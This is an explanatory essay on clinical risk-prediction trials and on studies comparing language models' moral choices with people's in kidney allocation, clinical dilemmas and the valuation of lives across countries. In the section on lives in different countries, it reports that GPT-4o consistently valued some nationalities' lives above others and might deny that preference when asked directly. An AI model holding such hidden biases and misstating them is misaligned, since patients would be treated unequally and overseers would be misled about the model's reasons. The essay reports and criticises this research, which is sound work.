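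Forecasts of sudden deterioration have a more obvious use, since staff can go and look at the patient. In a study published in 2024, Matthew Levin and colleagues tested alerts on four wards with 2,740 patients at the Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. On some wards, the model alerted the patient's team or the hospital's rapid response team. On the others, the model ran but nobody saw its alerts. The researchers had expected earlier warnings to reduce the number of patients who needed a higher level of care. After adjustment for differences between the patients, moves to a higher level of care were 43% more common on the wards with alerts. But fewer patients on those wards died in hospital or within 30 days (7.0%, compared with 9.3%).

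Both results make sense if staff moved patients who would otherwise have died on the ward. But the researchers didn't assign wards or patients at random, and with only four wards, one unusually good team could account for much of the difference. The reduction in deaths was also barely statistically significant.

Sarah Rossetti and colleagues reported a much larger and better controlled trial in 2025. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems either to use an early warning score called CONCERN or to continue as usual, and followed more than 60,000 hospital stays. The score is based on how nurses keep records, because nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them and write comments more often, sometimes before the patient's vital signs become alarming. In the units that used the score, patients' risk of dying at any given point in their stay was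 about 36% lower, and stays were about 11% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, much as they had at Mount Sinai.

This is strong evidence that a forecast can save lives, though the effect is surprisingly large for a score that mostly reflects nurses' concerns. Staff knew whether they had the score, so some of the benefit may have come from staff watching more closely for deterioration in general. The result also supports a modest version of the argument for better prediction, because the score didn't replace the nurses' judgement and may have worked by alerting doctors to it sooner.

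A randomised trial in Taiwan by Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues, published in 2024, tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. The trial included 39 doctors and nearly 16,000 patients. Of the patients whose doctors could receive the model's warnings, 3.6% died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. Nearly all of the benefit was among patients the model rated high-risk, where the death rate was 16% in the group with warnings and 23% in the group without.

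But accurate information doesn't always help. In 2021, Perry Wilson and colleagues at Yale reported a randomised trial of alerts telling doctors that a patient had acute kidney injury. Blood tests had already detected the condition, so the alerts didn't depend on a forecast. Among 6,030 patients in six hospitals, the alerts made no difference overall to whether patients got worse, needed dialysis or died. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died within two weeks, compared with 8.6% of those without. This difference may be due to chance, since the group was small, or the alerts may have prompted harmful treatment. Kidney injury has many causes and no single remedy, whereas the deterioration alerts gave staff a clear reason to examine the patient and consider intensive care.

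### What happens after an alert works

A model that saves lives also changes the records used to train its replacement. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with certain symptoms used to die, and that only 10 die now that the model's alert brings a doctor quickly. The old model still puts their risk at 30%, so it looks badly calibrated. If the hospital retrains it on recent records, the new model will put their risk at 10% and may stop sending the alert. Like the pneumonia patients with asthma, these patients would then be rated as safe because of care that they would lose as a result of the rating.

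The new model would score better on the usual measures. To avoid the mistake, the hospital would have to record every alert and what staff did about it, and estimate what would have happened if nobody had responded. It could keep some wards without alerts for comparison, as the trials did, but once staff believe the alerts save lives, withholding them from anyone becomes hard to justify.

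## Whether more capable models choose between patients as people do

If two patients need the same kidney and would live equally long with it, a more accurate survival forecast won't help anyone choose between them. The choice depends on what the chooser thinks matters. Such cases are a good test of whether more competent models are more likely to share people's values. If they are, the models that are best at other tasks should also make the choices closest to people's.

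Several research teams have compared models' choices with people's. Even the strongest models often disagree with people, and in one of the clearest comparisons they disagree more than weaker models do.

### Blame without a penalty

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 language models cases from an earlier study of human participants. Seven of the models could answer with or without reasoning first, which made 19 configurations. In each case, Patient A and Patient B both need a kidney, and whoever doesn't get one will probably die within a year. The only difference between the patients is that Patient B has a habit that can contribute to kidney failure, such as heavy drinking or smoking.

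The first questions asked whether Patient B was responsible for various things, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Is Patient B responsible for... | People | Models that reasoned first | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| the habit? | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| the kidney failure? | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| not getting the kidney? | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

Across all 19 configurations, the average for the habit was 4.43, almost the same as people's. On the other two questions, the models that reasoned first were closer to people than the rest. Taken alone, these results would support the idea that more capable models come to share people's values.

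In a second set of cases, people and models were asked whether the kidney should go to Patient A, Patient B, or the winner of a random draw. Patient B had given up the habit, and a doctor expected both patients to do equally well after a transplant. Of the people, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B, and the remaining 29% or so chose the draw. Models that reasoned before answering chose Patient A in 9.4% of their answers, and the other models in 24.7%. Nearly all the models' other answers were for the draw.

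If a hospital picked one person's answer at random for each case, Patient B would get the kidney about 18 times in 100, counting the half of the draws that Patient B would win. A model that always chose the draw would raise this to 50 times in 100. A committee that always followed the majority would never give Patient B the kidney.

The models also rated it more unfair than people did to decide on the basis of the habit, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9. People's average was close to the neutral point of 4, even though two-thirds of them chose Patient A.

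Whether Patient B could have known the risk affected the models' judgements much more than people's. The models' average rating of Patient B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.1 to 2.1 out of 7 when Patient B had no easy way to find out that the habit was dangerous. People's averages differed by only about 0.4 across the same conditions. The models also chose Patient A less often when Patient B could not have known (7.5% of answers, compared with 24.2%).

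Not every model followed the pattern. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, chose Patient A almost every time and never chose the draw. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, came closest to people's choices overall, but it gave the kidney to Patient B in about a fifth of its answers. The human participants were mostly from Western countries, and people elsewhere may hold different views about blame.

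### Why more reasoning did not close the gap

Among the seven models tested both with and without reasoning before they answered, reasoning raised the average rating of Patient B's responsibility for the kidney failure by 0.36 points, and for missing out on the kidney by 0.56. But it also raised the share of answers for the draw from 81.5% to 88.0%, which moved the models further from people's choices.

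Most of that rise came from two models. Reasoning cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's choices of Patient A from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five chose Patient A in at most 5% of answers with or without reasoning, so they had little room to move further from people's choices. Reasoning didn't move them closer either, though they had plenty of room to do so.

To find out why, Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning behind 450 answers from five models. In 279 of them, the model rated Patient B as highly responsible and still chose the draw. In 97% of those, it acknowledged Patient B's responsibility and then gave a fairness-based reason for setting it aside. People who choose Patient A also assume that someone who is responsible for an illness has a weaker claim to treatment. Reasoning more carefully about who is responsible does not establish that assumption,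 just as a better forecast of a caller's risk does not determine a cost ratio.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the 97% figure suggests. A program sorted the reasoning by keywords, and almost any defence of a random draw will mention fairness. For the two OpenAI models, the program sorted explanations written for the user, because OpenAI does not release their internal reasoning. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its answer.

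The format of the test accounts for some of the gap. In the main experiment, each model answered a long series of cases in one conversation and could see its earlier answers. When the researchers asked each question in its own conversation, the share of answers favouring the draw fell from 83% to 64%. That is still more than twice the share among people.

The researchers also tried cases about lung cancer treatment and hip replacement. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the draw every time for the kidney and the cancer treatment, but gave the hip operation to the non-smoker in 85% of its answers. Smoking doesn't cause the hip disease in these cases, but it makes infection after surgery more likely. The model may have treated smoking as relevant to how well the operation would go, but not as grounds for blame.

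### Why earlier models rarely flipped a coin

*Who Gets the Kidney?*, an earlier study by the same three researchers and a fourth, seems to contradict these results. The models it tested hardly ever chose to flip a coin between two patients, while people did so fairly often. The models still rarely chose this third option when the researchers reworded it, for example as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

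Hosseini and colleagues think the two studies' results differ because of the
patients described. In the 2025 study, patients could differ in age, drinking and number of dependants, which gave a model several possible grounds for a choice. In the 2026 study, they differed only in a past habit, which the doctor's forecast had made medically unimportant. The researchers also tested the wording of the third option on a smaller group of the 2026 models. These models chose it in 79.3% of answers when it was "decide randomly" and 73.5% when it was "flip a coin", so the wording can't explain why the two studies differ.

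The researchers' explanation is probably right, but some of the 2025 cases don't fully fit it. In a few, the patients differed only in how much they drank before their diagnosis, and the models mostly chose the lighter drinker, as people did. Perhaps the models did so because nobody had told them that both patients would do equally well, so heavy drinking could still suggest a worse outcome. The 2025 study also used mostly older models, and it didn't include questions about responsibility and fairness in the same conversation. Giving the same models both sets of patients would help show which of these differences matters.

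The 2025 study also shows how models combine several facts, because it compared their rankings of eight kinds of patient with those of 289 people. People usually gave more weight to youth than to light drinking, but would choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient regardless of the other facts, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

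When one patient had the stronger claim on every criterion, over 90% of people typically agreed on the choice, and the models agreed with them. The models diverged from the majority mainly in cases researchers had designed to divide people. For example, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited. A hospital that tested a model only on easy cases would therefore overestimate how well it agreed with people on hard ones.

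### Inferring priorities from clinical choices

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, compared models with doctors instead of the public. They used 50 dilemmas between two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. GPT-5.2, one of the models they tested, drafted the dilemmas from published cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited 24 of the 50 they kept. Twelve models available in January 2026 each answered every case ten times, and 25 American physicians each answered every case once.

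The researchers wanted to know how much weight each model and physician gave to four values from medical ethics. These are autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (being fair to everyone affected). Their method has four steps:

1. For each value, give each option a score of +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither.
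2. Subtract the second option's score from the first's. Call the result Δ, so that a positive Δ means the first option does better on that value.
3. Find the four weights w that best explain the choices across all 50 cases, using the formula below, where p is the share of answers that choose the first option.
4. Convert the weights into percentages that add up to 100%.

log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A × Δ_A + w_B × Δ_B + w_N × Δ_N + w_J × Δ_J

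The conversion divides each weight by 0.262, takes the exponential of the result, and divides that by the sum of the four exponentials. The researchers chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of simulated decision-makers. The table shows the physicians as a group and six of the models.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
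| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Eight of the 12 models fell within the physicians' range, meaning they were no further from the group's priorities than 95% of individual physicians were. The other four, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the weight.

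These percentages make the difference in behaviour look larger than it is, because the conversion magnifies small differences between weights. Suppose one option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, the other does the reverse, and neither affects harm or justice. The fitted weights imply that physicians would choose the first option about 56% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 22%, which is a substantial gap but much smaller than the figures of 43.7% and 6.1% suggest.

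However, the physicians' range is a generous standard. Each physician answered each case only once, so estimates of their individual priorities are imprecise, which widens the range. For 14 of the 25 physicians, the researchers couldn't rule out that all four values had equal weight. The range is also based on overall distance, which can hide a tendency the models share. All 12 models gave autonomy less weight than the physicians did as a group, and six gave it less than any individual physician did.

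The results also depend on the scores in the first step. Eight physicians later scored all the options again, and pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the scores on average. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a value at all. With the new scores, only six of the 12 models kept the same top priority, and only two kept all four values in the same order. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed much less, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest away. The study is therefore better evidence that some models differ from these physicians than that a particular model puts, say, avoiding harm first. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mostly through academic hospitals, and may not represent American doctors.

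In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues repeated the test with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Autonomy's share was 12.0%, about twice GPT-5.2's, and the model fell just inside the physicians' range. This result is consistent with convergence. But OpenAI may have changed how it trained the model as well as making it more capable, and comparing one pair of versions can't show which change was responsible.

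### One consistent adviser and many divided doctors

The physicians often disagreed with each other. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70% of their votes. In 82% of the cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent in cases that divided the physicians. The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides before ending in the same recommendation.

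This comparison can mislead because it sets repeated answers from one model against single answers from many people. One physician who answered the same case ten times might be just as consistent. The models' priorities varied from one model to another about as much as the physicians' did from one physician to another. *Who Gets the Kidney?* defends the comparison by arguing that a hospital would probably use one model repeatedly, so patients would get that model's answers.

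Suppose 10,000 patients face a decision on which doctors split 60–40. If each patient sees a different doctor, about 4,000 will get the less popular recommendation. If they all consult the same model, they will probably all get the same recommendation, possibly the one most doctors would reject. A patient who dislikes the advice can't get a real second opinion by asking the same model again.

Consistency has advantages too. A patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty, and consistency is part of the reason formulas often beat experts. When doctors disagree, it would be more useful for a model to say so and ask the patient which outcome matters more to her than to vary its advice at random to match their 60–40 split. With random variation, a patient who cares most about staying independent would get suitable advice only by luck. Chandak and colleagues suggest consulting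 several models with different priorities, but they note that somebody would still have to choose the models and decide how to combine their answers.

### Lives in different countries

A well-known 2025 result concerns a difference that few people would defend. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders. From many such answers, they estimated a utility for each outcome. To compare lives in different countries, they assumed that the utility of N lives in a given country follows the curve

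U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where a and b can differ between countries. They could then find how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. It also valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. The researchers note that the model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly.

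Forcing the model to pick "A" or "B" can't by itself explain the unequal exchange rate. A model with no preference would choose each country about equally often once the researchers had swapped the order, so its exchange rate would be close to 1:1. GPT-4o must have favoured some countries fairly consistently.

The size of the ratio is less certain, because it is very sensitive to the curve. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp(difference in b / a). A difference of 1.15 gives a rate of about 10:1 if a is 0.5, but only about 3:1 if a is 1. A small a means the model's choices hardly distinguish between ten lives and a hundred. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore seem to value nationalities very unequally, even if its preference between them is mild.

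In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated a smaller version of the experiment on five other models. They asked each question both by itself and as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The models' broad ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed much the same, but a typical exchange rate changed by a factor of about 2.5 from one task to another, enough to turn 10:1 into 4:1 or 25:1. These results give reason to doubt that a model has one fixed exchange rate for lives, but they don't show that the original figure was wrong, because the new study didn't include GPT-4o.

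More capable models didn't choose more consistently. In a related test, models compared countries on traits such as beauty and life expectancy. The surrounding task affected the choices of Claude Sonnet 4.6 most and those of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, least, but five models are too few to establish a trend. Simply rewording the prompt may affect choices less than changing the task does. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that models' decisions in short scenarios varied by 2.5% across five versions of the prompt, compared with 9.3% for their answers to a questionnaire about values.

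Treating countries differently isn't always a sign of bias. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asked models how much compensation people should get for an hour's delay, and the amounts varied by country. The study takes no position on which approach is fair, but notes that wages and living costs could justify some of the variation. They are much harder to accept as reasons to value patients' lives differently by country.

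Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had preferences more similar to one another's. This doesn't show that their preferences became more like people's. The researchers suspect that the models converge because they are trained on much of the same text. If so, they could also come to share any biases in that text.

### Capability or training

None of these comparisons between strong and weak models isolates the effect of capability. A stronger model is usually newer and larger, and its developer may have trained it on different text and with different rules about what to say.

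Switching a model's reasoning on and off comes closest to a controlled comparison, since its training stays the same. But this shows only the effect of thinking for longer, which is itself easy to misjudge. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning models gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas than GPT-4o did, meaning they were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the comparison with several versions of each prompt. When the prompt described the runaway trolley dilemma in full and no longer asked for advice, GPT-4o chose the utilitarian answer 99% to 100% of the time, as the reasoning models did. Much of the apparent effect of reasoning on that dilemma had come from the wording. On some other prompts, the reasoning models still gave more utilitarian answers.

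Results are clearer when the training changes and the underlying model stays the same. *Who Gets the Kidney?* further trained four open models on 3,960 kidney decisions by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 58% of these people's other decisions before this training and 77% after it. The models also moved towards people's preference for lighter drinkers. They had learned to copy a particular group without becoming generally more intelligent.

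Models trained to copy people's choices began to choose coin flips when the training data included them, but did not learn what makes people hesitate. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

Hosseini and colleagues accept that training against discrimination probably encourages models to choose a random draw, but they doubt this is the whole explanation, because the models call it unfair to penalise the habit and because reasoning strengthens the pattern. Neither point rules out training as the cause. Developers could have taught the models a general belief in equal treatment, which the models would apply more consistently when they reason for longer.

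A better experiment would train a small and a large version of the same model identically in how to treat patients, then repeat this with different training. If the large versions reached the same conclusions whatever their developers had taught them, that would be evidence that capability shapes values. None of these studies did this. Developers and users can clearly change models' choices through training, and also through instructions, as the triage experiment showed, but the separate effect of capability is unknown.

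### What agreement with people would prove

A model that always agreed with people might still lack appropriate values, because the majority could be wrong and the model would then be wrong in the same way. It is also unclear whether agreeing with people should mean following the majority, and never giving Patient B the kidney, or matching the spread of opinion, and giving it to Patient B about 18 times in 100.

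Disagreement with people doesn't prove the model wrong, either. There is a good case for the random draw. Both patients will probably die without the kidney and would do equally well with it. Doctors also can't easily tell how much of a drinking habit was a free choice and how much was due to addiction or poverty, and an equal chance avoids making someone's life depend on that judgement.

There is also a case for choosing Patient A. If Patient B knew the risk and took it anyway, it may seem unfair that Patient A must face an even chance of death as a result. Someone who accepts this argument will think the draw ignores a real difference between the patients. Hosseini and colleagues don't take a side, and say there is no consensus that doctors should consider such behaviour.

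If intelligence brings moral insight, the strongest models should agree with each other and have good reasons where they differ from the public. Some of the kidney results fit this prediction. In the analysis of written reasoning, the leading models chose the draw in 98% of answers and the smaller ones in 72%. But similar training by different developers would produce the same pattern. Other results fit poorly. Leading models gave beneficence from 16% to 68% of the weight in the clinical dilemmas, and GPT-4o valued lives differently by country.

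Comparing models with people is still useful, because a hospital can examine the cases where they disagree. The next step is to ask whether the people affected would accept the model's reason. Someone who chose Patient A might change her mind on learning that Patient B had no way of knowing the risk, but few patients would accept their nationality as a reason for getting less care. The people in the kidney study answered without seeing the models' arguments for a random draw. Asking them again after showing them those arguments would help to show whether they had overlooked something or would still disagree.
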